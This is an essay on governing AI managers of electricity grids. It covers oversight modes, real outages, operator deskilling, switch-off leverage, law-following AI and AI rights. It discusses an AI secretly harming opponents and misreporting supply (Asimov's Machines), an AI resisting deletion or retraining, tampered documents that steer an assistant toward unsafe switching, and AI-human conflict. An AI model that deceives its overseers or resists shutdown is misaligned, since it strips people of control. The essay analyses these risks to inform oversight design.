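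A dispatcher who suspects a problem still has to judge the AI's plan. Thapa and colleagues imagine an attacker who tampers with the documents a grid operator's AI assistant uses. The assistant then recommends an unsafe switching action, and an operator who is short of time and tired of alerts accepts it because it looks like normal procedure. They argue that explanations should help control room staff decide whether to trust the system, override it or fall back on something else. An explanation would therefore need to include how uncertain the system is, where its information came from and which limits the plan would break.

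People may also think harder when the software offers several plans than when it asks for a yes or no. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes GridOptions, one of the first AI advisory tools in a transmission control room. It suggests different ways to prevent overloaded lines over the next 24 hours, and operators choose between them. But a choice of plans wouldn't help in the freezing town if the software ranked them all by the number of customers disconnected, because every plan near the top would cut off the old district. The software would have to use a different objective to produce at least one of the plans.

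### Which decisions can wait for approval?

On 28 April 2025, the electricity system of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed. Digital Substation, a trade publication, puts the loss at 25,638 MW in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal, which was all the demand in both countries. Restoring supply took 16 hours in Spain and 12 in Portugal. The published explanations don't involve AI, but they give an idea of how little time people in a control room can have to act.

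*Iberian blackout* (Bialek, 2026), a lecture by a power engineer at Imperial College London, describes how the grid collapsed. High voltage made power plants disconnect themselves. Each disconnection reduced the flow on the lines, which raised the voltage further and disconnected more plants. The grid lost about 1,000 MW in the first minute. The total reached about 1,500 MW in the next 20 seconds and 2,500 MW within another second. The whole system was down less than a minute and a half after the first plant disconnected. A dispatcher who needed 30 seconds to read and approve each response could have approved only two in that time.

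*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) describes four ways to combine AI with human oversight. The right one for a task depends largely on how quickly someone must act and how much harm a mistake could do.

| Oversight mode | What people do | Speed and consequences | Suitable tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human out of the loop | Set safety limits and fallbacks beforehand | Milliseconds, too fast for people | Balancing load, stopping a cascade of failures |
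| Human on the loop | Watch, and interrupt or take over if necessary | Stable conditions, with time to step in | Steady operation, predicting maintenance needs |
| Human in the loop | Approve each important action before it happens | Time to ask, and a mistake could do major harm | Restoring service, reconfiguring the network |
| Human in command | Set the goals, limits and rules for escalation | Great uncertainty, with political and ethical trade-offs | Large-scale failures, disaster recovery |

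The AI's plan goes ahead if staff on the loop do nothing, but it needs approval from staff in the loop. Requiring approval therefore protects people better against an inattentive dispatcher, but it would be dangerous when the grid needs an immediate response. Sharma and Pursiainen base these modes on earlier research and technical standards, and haven't tested them on a grid. They expect infrastructure to use several modes at the same time.

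Load shedding could combine three of them. If a generator fails in the freezing town, automatic relays have to cut 20 MW immediately. Once the grid is stable, the dispatcher can decide which district stays dark for the rest of the evening, under priorities that officials set in advance. If the relays cut off the new district first, she has a couple of hours to decide because its houses hold their heat, whereas people in the old district would get cold while she was still studying the options. The relays should therefore cut off the customers who can best manage a short time without power. If the shortage is already forecast by noon, she has all afternoon to decide.

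### When human intervention causes the outage

People may also make things worse. About half an hour before the Iberian blackout, power began to oscillate across the network. To calm it, operators took the standard measures of reconnecting ten high-voltage lines, reducing exports to France and switching off some reactors (coils that lower the voltage). Bialek explains that these measures also raised the voltage. When it later climbed too fast, reactors could have helped lower it, but in Spain staff switch them by hand.

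The control room was only one cause. In a report published by ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, an expert panel blamed many interacting factors, including gaps in voltage control and the disconnection of generators. Some automatic equipment also made the problem worse. When supply fell, relays disconnected customers to restore the balance, as designed, but this further reduced the flow on the lines, so the voltage rose again and more plants disconnected. Faster automatic voltage control would probably have helped, but disconnecting customers faster might only have made the collapse happen sooner.

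Even careful staff can do more harm than good if the AI manager is usually right. Suppose it makes 1,000 plans and 20 of them are bad. If staff stop 80 percent of the bad plans and mistakenly stop 5 percent of the good ones, they block 16 bad plans and 49 good ones, so about three-quarters of their overrides are mistakes. Overriding is still worthwhile if a bad plan does more than about three times as much damage as a needless override. That is plausible when a plan could leave people without heat, but less so for routine switching. An owner who asks staff to approve everything may therefore get worse results than one who asks them to review only the decisions that could seriously hurt someone.

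### Authority and the ability to take over

On 28 August 2023, British air traffic control staff had to take over from their flight-planning software when it couldn't process the data for one flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The system went into maintenance mode, which stopped all automatic processing of flight plans, according to Aviation News' *UK CAA publishes 2023 NATS failure interim report*. An independent panel set up by the British regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority, investigated the failure and published its findings in *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure*.

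The Independent reports that a junior engineer on site began checks immediately, but 34 minutes passed before anyone contacted the senior engineer, who was on call elsewhere. The system then couldn't readily verify the senior engineer's login. The necessary restart could only be done on site, and getting there took an hour and a half. The senior engineer had the authority and knowledge to fix the problem but couldn't do so for at least two hours.

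Staff couldn't keep the service running in the meantime. According to Aviation News' *British air traffic control meltdown*, the centre had seven terminals for entering flight plans by hand, but nobody had trained the staff to enter full plans. They could process 60 an hour, about 8 percent of the 700 to 800 in a typical busy hour. The failure disrupted more than 700,000 passengers' journeys. The air traffic company said it maintained safety throughout, which was possible partly because aircraft can wait on the ground, whereas a grid has no equivalent queue. The CAA's *Addendum* (2026) reports that the industry has since completed all 34 of the panel's recommendations or made them part of its normal practice.

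Staff also need to know that they won't lose their bonus or job for using their authority. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends that nobody who oversees an AI system should benefit from approving its output, and that employers should remove targets that discourage careful checking. A dispatcher whose bonus depends on electricity sales would have a reason to let the AI manager favour the largest customer.

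### Does supervising AI wear down the skills it requires?

Mitchell and colleagues mainly argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They start from the irony of automation, which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a machine does, the less its operators practise, so they are least prepared when they have to step in. AI agents add to the problem by asking for approval so often that people stop reading what they approve. If developers then train an agent on those approvals, it may learn to produce confident, simple plans that tired people accept, and the next approvals will be even less careful.

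Much of the evidence on skill loss comes from programmers, students and doctors, and few studies have measured the loss directly. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found only one. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. They compared 1,443 procedures that the doctors did without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. The study wasn't randomised, so differences between patients or seasons may explain some of the fall.

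A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of procedures before they used AI and in 27.2 percent after they stopped using it. The confidence interval for the later figure extends down to about 23 percent, so the trial doesn't rule out a moderate loss. The seven less experienced doctors did better while they had the AI, but the researchers found no lasting gain or loss after adjusting for differences between patients.

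These doctors kept doing colonoscopies while the AI pointed out possible growths. A dispatcher who only confirms an AI manager's switching plans no longer practises making them, so she might lose more skill than the doctors did. Serious shortages are rare, so even without AI a dispatcher may get little practice deciding which districts to cut off.

Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to AI agents as they did to search engines, because people must follow and authorise an agent's series of actions as it works, rather than just assess the results of a search. Dispatchers in a control room would adapt especially slowly, because they would see few shortages in which to learn from their mistakes. Better explanations might help, but Mitchell and colleagues point out that people need the same critical skills to use them.

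Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular work without AI, breaks, and rotation between tasks. Staff could also write down their own decision before they see the system's. To measure attention, a utility could plant known errors in the AI's plans, either in a simulator or with the faulty commands blocked before they reach a breaker. If staff caught 12 out of 20, the utility would know they were missing about 40 percent of errors of that kind. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest tracking whether staff spend less time on each plan while approving just as many. They warn that this is workplace surveillance, and staff who know about it could leave each plan open longer without reading it.

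### Protection that doesn't depend on attention

An *interlock* is a device that blocks a dangerous action whatever command it receives. A microwave oven has one that stops it from running with the door open. On a grid, an interlock could keep a hospital's breaker closed unless a person turned a key, even if the AI manager told it to open. Sharma and Pursiainen cite a 2024 international technical report on putting safety functions that don't use AI around equipment that AI controls. To be independent, an interlock needs its own sensors and settings that the AI manager can't change.

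Engineers can also set operating limits in advance, for example by blocking any command that would take a battery's reserve below 10 megawatt-hours. They would have to test different limits, because the grid performed well below its best with the one in RAND's simulation.

Like any hard constraint, an interlock can fail in a deep shortage. An interlock that kept the old district connected in freezing weather could bring down the whole grid in a 40 MW shortage, when both districts must lose power. The relays that prevent a total collapse would need to override it. Those relays can also respond wrongly, as they did in Spain, because they do only what their designers expected to be useful.

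Staff therefore need a manual fallback as well. In HSToday's *Critical Infrastructure and the AI Control Problem*, Mark Bailey of the National Intelligence University argues that AI should supplement traditional controls rather than replace them. He also recommends exercises that simulate rare events.

An exercise can also test whether the fallback is fast enough. Thapa and colleagues recommend measuring the time from the start of a problem until someone contains it, including the time spent checking the alarm, understanding it, getting approval, acting and confirming that the action worked. A utility could run one shift a month without the AI manager and time each of these steps, beginning with shifts when demand is low. A drill like this might have revealed the missing training and the login problem in air traffic control before they became apparent on a public holiday.

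### What does switching off cost?

If a utility's AI manager keeps violating a public mandate, a government could threaten to order it switched off. The threat works only if the utility believes the government would carry it out. Suppose the AI manager favours a data centre over homes, at a cost to the public of $2 million each winter. In the first year, the staff still know how to run the grid and the old software is still installed. A winter without the AI manager would therefore cost only $500,000 in extra fuel and longer outages, so the government's threat is credible.

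Five years later, experienced dispatchers have retired, the utility has scrapped the old software, and new equipment depends on switching that is too fast for people. A winter without the AI manager would now cost $20 million. The utility knows that the government would lose more by carrying out its threat than by tolerating the violation.

The utility may have gained this leverage without planning to, since each step towards dependence could have been a sensible way to save money. The leverage doesn't require the AI manager to have a goal of staying switched on either. An AI with that goal would benefit from the same dependence, so officials couldn't tell from the dependence alone whether the AI had it. In British air traffic control in 2023, switching off the flight-planning system would have cut capacity by more than 90 percent, so no minister could easily have threatened to do so.

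Governments can also fine the utility or take it over while the software keeps running. But a utility can pay the fine and carry on as before, and new managers can't change the AI manager's objective without the necessary passwords, documents and engineers, some of which the software's supplier may control. CISA advises owners to ask whether a product can run on their own premises without constant access to the supplier's cloud. If it can't, the supplier may also be able to threaten to switch it off.

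A government's threat to order the AI manager off can be credible even if the manual fallback is worse than the AI. In the worked example with a hospital, homes and a data centre, the hospital and homes need 70 of the 120 MW. If staff have shown in drills that they can run the grid by hand at 70 MW, the government can order the AI manager off without cutting power to any home. The data centre would lose its supply and the utility would lose the income from it, giving both companies a reason to settle the dispute.

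## Should an AI manager simply obey the government?

In most of the conflicts so far, a government was protecting households from an AI manager or its owner, so obeying the government would have helped. But governments can also misuse a power grid. Suppose people in the freezing town's old district have been protesting against the government for three nights. A minister orders the AI manager to cut the district's electricity until they go home, although there is no shortage.

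A good design has to handle both that order and an ordinary one. In the 20-megawatt shortage, officials tell the AI manager to cut off the new district and spare the old one, because the old houses get cold too quickly.

### The case for obedience

An elected government has an authority that utilities and software companies lack, because voters can remove its ministers and courts can hear complaints against them. Obedience also makes it clear who is responsible, because a minister can't blame the AI manager for a cut she ordered.

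Obedience works well in an ordinary shortage, because officials can correct the system's objective at the time, even if nobody foresaw the problem. Without obedience, the software or the company that trained it would have to judge the government's orders, and the system could then refuse a minister for bad reasons as well as good ones.

In the protest, however, an obedient system turns off the heating in 5,000 homes. On a grid run by people, the minister would need dispatchers and perhaps repair crews to cooperate. If she needed six people and each independently had a one-in-five chance of refusing, she would get her way only about a quarter of the time. An obedient AI manager would remove this reliance on an "imperfectly loyal" workforce, which *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) calls a significant safeguard against tyranny.

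*The HAL dilemma* (2025), a commentary from the American think tank Brookings, argues that obedience may be more dangerous than rebellion. By obedience, it means carrying out an instruction literally, whatever the person intended. The title refers to the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which kills its crew to complete its mission. The commentary's examples include a stock market crash that trading algorithms triggered. It doesn't discuss orders from governments.

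The argument still applies to a vague order. If the minister told the AI manager to make sure the old district was quiet by midnight, turning off the heating might be its most effective method. She could then say that she never ordered the cut, so literal obedience would also make it unclear who was responsible. But she meant her original order exactly as she gave it, so a system that understood her better would only carry it out more reliably.

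The AI manager also has more than one government to obey. Even in an ordinary shortage, the mayor might order it to keep the old district's power on while the state governor orders it off, and the regulator might allow cuts only in rotation. If the system obeyed the latest order, each official would try to be the last to give one. If it always obeyed the most senior official, a governor could overrule a regulator that the law had made independent. The builders need to know who may order what, and they can find this only in the law.

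### Obeying the law instead

O'Keefe and colleagues propose that AI agents should be loyal to the people they work for, but only within the law. They contrast such agents with "AI henchmen", which break the law whenever this helps their employer and they expect to get away with it.

Their case is strongest for AI systems that governments use, because the usual penalties work badly there. In one of their examples, a prison warden forges a doctor's note to deny a prisoner his medicine, and the prisoner's eyesight is permanently damaged. The prisoner could sue a human warden for violating his constitutional rights, but not an AI warden, because the relevant statute allows suits only against a "person". If the state is immune and the AI deceived the medical staff, he has nobody to sue. A household that lost power to its medical equipment could face the same problem if a state agency ran the AI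 manager. Designing the system to refuse in the first place is therefore more important.

If the law lets officials cut power only to protect the grid, a law-following AI manager would refuse the order against the protesters. It would obey the order to spare the old district in a shortage if the officials had the authority to set priorities. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, argue that democratically enacted laws are a more legitimate limit on AI than moral principles from outside the law. Such laws are also usually clearer, and courts can settle disputes about them.

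However, present law imposes no duties on AI systems, because it places duties on persons. *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* (O'Keefe, 2025) says that telling AI to follow the law is like saying "cows should follow the law". O'Keefe and his colleagues want the law to impose duties directly on AI agents, without necessarily giving them rights.

Duties copied from human law may leave gaps. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that an action may be harmless when a person does it but harmful at the speed or scale of AI. A dispatcher who interrupts one home's supply for ten minutes does little damage. An AI manager with access to remotely controlled meters could interrupt every protest organiser's supply for ten minutes every hour, and a law about cutting off districts might not cover this.

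The minister could also claim that there was a shortage, but the AI manager could check its meters and refuse if the grid had power to spare. She would be more likely to succeed if she waited for a real shortage and then ordered the protesters' district cut off first. If the law lets officials choose the order of cuts, a law-following system might have no grounds to refuse. Britain's alphabetical rota makes such favouritism easier to detect, because anyone with the list can see whose turn it is.

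Law-following AI also gives no protection against a bad law. If parliament lets ministers cut off any district during unrest, the system will follow their orders to do so. In an ordinary shortage, the law often doesn't rank customers, so the system still has to rely on its objective.

### When nobody is sure what the law requires

Suppose the law also allows cuts "to protect public safety", and the minister says the protests are dangerous. O'Keefe and colleagues consider letting the AI decide for itself whether the cuts are legal, but worry that it might reach radically unorthodox conclusions and act on them. The AI could instead predict how a court would rule. That would tie its decision to a human authority, but courts are unlikely ever to rule on some legal limits on governments. The AI would also have to ignore improper influences on the ruling, such as a judge who takes bribes.

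*Law-Following AI 1*, an earlier version of the proposal, has the system consult a "Counselor" when it recognises that it is too uncertain. The Counselor could be a human lawyer or an automated legal expert. This suits the protest, because leaving the power on while a lawyer reads the order does little harm, but there is no time to consult anyone when a grid is about to collapse.

O'Keefe and colleagues leave open how much legal risk an AI may take. One approach is to compare the two possible mistakes. Let p be the probability that the order is illegal, H the harm of carrying out an illegal order and D the harm of refusing a legal one. Refusing does less expected harm if

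pH > (1 − p)D, or p > D / (D + H).

If obeying an illegal order against the protesters would do nine times as much harm as refusing a legal one, the system should refuse once p exceeds 10 percent. In a severe shortage, refusing a legal order might do nine times as much harm as obeying an illegal one, so p would have to exceed 90 percent. With p at 40 percent, the system would refuse the minister in the protest and obey her in the shortage. But whoever sets H and D has considerable power, and a government that controlled them could make refusal almost impossible.

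Whose interpretation of the law the AI manager follows matters just as much. An American president can issue legal interpretations that bind the executive branch, and O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether a law-following AI could reject one without intruding on that authority. If the AI manager must accept whatever the minister's own lawyers tell it, its ability to refuse unlawful orders protects very little. If a single judge can set the interpretation for every system in the country, one mistake will affect all of them at once. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that randomly chosen panels of judges could hear such disputes first.

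Even settled rules need interpretation. The 2025 workshop discussed whether an AI should follow the wording of a law or its purpose. Suppose a rota limits each outage to three hours, but the next block isn't ready to disconnect. A system that follows the wording restores power on time and risks overloading the grid, while one that follows the purpose may wait ten minutes. Most people would accept the delay, but a system that may depart from the wording for good reasons is harder to check.

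### How far may a refusal go?

A machine that refuses bad orders might go on to overrule people for their own good. In Isaac Asimov's story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), four supercomputers called the Machines manage the world's economy in 2052. They begin to make small errors that hurt members of a movement against them. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin concludes that the Machines are deliberately weakening their opponents because they have decided that humanity needs them, and that they keep this secret because people would resent it.

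Asimov defends the Machines on the grounds that they manage the Earth's resources better than people ever could and have removed the usual causes of war. Calvin also argues that people never controlled their future, since economic forces and the environment limited their choices. By the same reasoning, if an AI manager saved hundreds of lives every winter, residents might prefer it to a minister who wanted to use their heating as a weapon.

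A system like this would probably refuse to cut off a peaceful protest about taxes. But if the old district protested against the AI manager itself, the Machines' reasoning would support giving the district a few more "faults". In the ordinary shortage, the system would follow the officials' priorities only when it agreed with them. When it disagreed, it might misreport the supply. Nobody could find out whether its judgement was good, because it would hide the evidence.

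A safer refusal is open and limited. The AI manager declines to send the command, records the reason and leaves the breakers and the off switch working, so it remains corrigible. One weakness is that the minister could still send a crew to disconnect the district by hand, but she would again need people, and they could refuse. An AI manager that could physically stop her could also stop a better minister from protecting the old district in a shortage.

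### An operator with nothing to sell

Electricity markets have already had to deal with control rooms being run in the wrong interests. A typical American utility once owned the power stations and the lines and ran the control room. Suppose its own station produced electricity for $50 per megawatt-hour and a rival's for $40. Using its own station for 100 MW would cost $1,000 an hour more, but the utility could keep the sale by saying the lines had no room for the rival's power.

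In 1996 FERC, the US energy regulator, ordered utilities to open their lines to competitors on equal terms. It also encouraged independent system operators, which run the grid without owning it. FERC said these operators and their staff should have no financial interest in the companies that trade on the grid. Britain went further in 2024, when the government bought the national electricity system operator from National Grid and made it a public body.

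An AI manager could work for a similar operator, one that owns no power stations, batteries or data centres. That removes the owner's commercial interest but not necessarily the software vendor's. Some of the largest AI companies also run data centres, so a vendor could influence which users lose power while being one of those users. Eschenbaum's study of Australian batteries suggests a supplier can matter even when it doesn't own the equipment.

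The rules on independence would therefore have to cover the vendor. The operator could refuse to buy from any company that also serves generators or large users on its grid, though this might exclude the vendors with the best software. A less drastic rule would let the vendor supply the AI manager but not change it. The operator would keep its own copy and test every update on simulated shortages before installing it.

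In an ordinary shortage, an independent operator has no financial reason to favour a data centre. But like any other owner, it would cut off the old district if its software counted customers. An operator that is independent of companies may also still be influenced by ministers. In Texas, a letter from the governor was enough to make ERCOT stop approving new data centres.

A legislature could forbid ministers to give the operator orders about particular districts, but banning all instructions would also stop ministers from protecting people at risk from cold. It would be better for the government to set general priorities and publish them in advance, and for the operator to apply them. The minister could then require the operator to spare badly insulated homes in every shortage, but could not have it cut off the protesters without first changing the rules in public.

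### Bargaining with the AI

If an AI had its own goals and could plan ways to get around human control, trying to keep it subordinate might provoke the conflict people want to avoid. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) makes this argument about artificial general intelligence, defined there as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work and can carry out long-term plans. The law treats such an AI as property, so its owner may delete or retrain it once its goals become inconvenient. The AI therefore has a reason to resist, which gives people a reason to act first.

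They illustrate this with a game in which "attack" means trying to destroy the other side or permanently take away its power.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other side does. So both attack and end up with 1,000 each, although both would prefer 3,000. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*. Threatening the AI with legal penalties wouldn't help much, because it already expects people to switch it off.

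A right not to be deleted may not help either. Suppose people make the AI work for them but give up t of their 5,000 to treat it well. The AI prefers obeying to attacking only if t is above 1,000. People prefer this arrangement to leaving the AI alone only if they keep more than 3,000, so t must be below 2,000. A t of 1,500 meets both conditions. But if a successful attack is worth 3,999 to people instead of 5,000, t must be above 1,000 and below 999, which is impossible. The AI may also doubt that people will keep a promise to give up so much.

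Salib and Goldstein therefore propose that AIs should be able to own property, make contracts and sue for damages, as companies can. Nobody could enforce a contract not to attack, because the side that was attacked might not survive to sue. But courts can enforce many small exchanges, such as computing power for medical research, and each exchange leaves both sides better off. If trade added 3,000 to each side's payoff from peace, peace would be worth 6,000 to each, while attacking a peaceful partner would still be worth only 5,000. But a side that expected an attack would still do better by attacking, so trade makes peace possible without guaranteeing it.

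Officials might buy an AI grid manager's reserve instead of ordering its release, which could work if the two sides agreed on a price in advance. In a shortage, if households valued electricity at $5,000 per megawatt-hour, 60 megawatt-hours would be worth $300,000 to them, and a system that controlled the only reserve could demand nearly all of that. It would also have a reason to understate how much it held. Utilities have a duty to serve partly so that households don't have to bargain with a monopoly.

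In the protest case, an AI that could turn down contracts might refuse the minister's order to cut the power, or it might do it for a fee. The right to trade wouldn't make the AI care about the district. But it could make compensating the residents easier, since an AI with property could pay damages. Salib and Goldstein regard these rights as a foundation for imposing legal duties on AIs.

The main objection to AI rights is that they would give resources to systems that may have no interests. If an AI is no better off for having money or computing power, people give up something useful and nobody gains. Salib and Goldstein answer that their argument doesn't depend on AIs being conscious, just as companies can own property without being conscious. The rights are meant to keep humans safe, and this requires only that the AI respond to incentives.

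This answer shows that the law can give property to something without feelings. But a company's wealth normally benefits its shareholders and creditors, whereas an AI might spend its earnings on a goal that no person shares. Paying it makes sense only as a way to keep peace with something dangerous. Salib and Goldstein limit their argument to AIs of moderate power and think people can still reliably control today's systems. By their own test, the software in the freezing town should get no rights. If a utility can't safely switch off a weak AI manager, restoring the manual fallback is a better remedy than paying the software.

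Bargaining can also fail between rational parties. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein, 2025) applies a standard model of war to AI. Suppose people and an AI dispute resources worth 100, the AI has a 30 percent chance of winning, and fighting does 10 worth of damage to each side. The AI expects 20 from fighting and people expect 60, so both would prefer any deal that gives the AI between 20 and 40. But if the AI thinks its chance is 60 percent, it will demand at least 50, while people who still think its chance is 30 percent will offer no more than 40. Goldstein expects such misjudgements because AI capabilities are hard to measure and AI systems are hard to interpret. A rapid gain in capability could also lead the AI to reopen an agreed deal.

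His remedies include better measurement, limits on improvements in AI capabilities and letting AIs take part in democratic institutions. The Debrief's *Conflict or Coexistence?* quotes him as saying that conflict becomes rational for AIs once they control enough resources to outweigh people's advantage in designing them to be shut down. This is a problem for the rights proposal, because property rights would let AIs acquire resources. An AI manager that spent its earnings on batteries would be in a stronger position at the next negotiation. Salib and Goldstein accept that catastrophic conflict could still happen under their scheme.

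A comment on the forum version of *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* compares negotiating with a vastly superior AI to ants negotiating with humans. Salib and Goldstein agree that a sufficiently powerful AI might need nothing from people, but they expect trade to remain worthwhile for longer than most people assume. Even an AI that was better than people at every task might pay them to do some tasks if its own time was worth more elsewhere.

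### If the government no longer needs the district

Obedience, law and independent operators protect the old district only if the government has some reason to care about it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that people could lose influence over the main systems of society as AI gradually improves, even if no AI is hostile. Governments have a reason to keep citizens healthy and reasonably content because they depend on them for taxes, labour and soldiers. If AI did most of this work, that reason would weaken.

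Suppose the old district pays $1 million a day in taxes because its residents have jobs, and a power cut stops all of it. Cutting the district off for ten days costs the government $10 million. If automation reduces the district's taxes to $50,000 a day, the same cut costs only $500,000. In an ordinary shortage, the government might also start to put data centres ahead of homes, because data centres would bring in most of its revenue. An obedient AI manager would carry out that policy, as would a law-following manager if the law changed to require it, or an independent operator that applied the government's published priorities. A contract between the government and an AI wouldn't help the residents either, since they wouldn't be a party to it.

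*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people gradually lose power. Voters could interrupt that progress, since an unemployed resident has the same vote as an engineer, and a government that left homes cold to keep data centres running might lose the next election. The Texas governor put residents before new data centres, but Texas still depends on its residents' work, so his decision is weak evidence of what a government would do if it no longer needed that work.

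Elections also protect people less if a government can cut off a district for protesting. Legislatures could put the protection of homes into a constitution, or require a large majority to repeal it. They are more likely to do so while governments still depend on the people who live in those homes.
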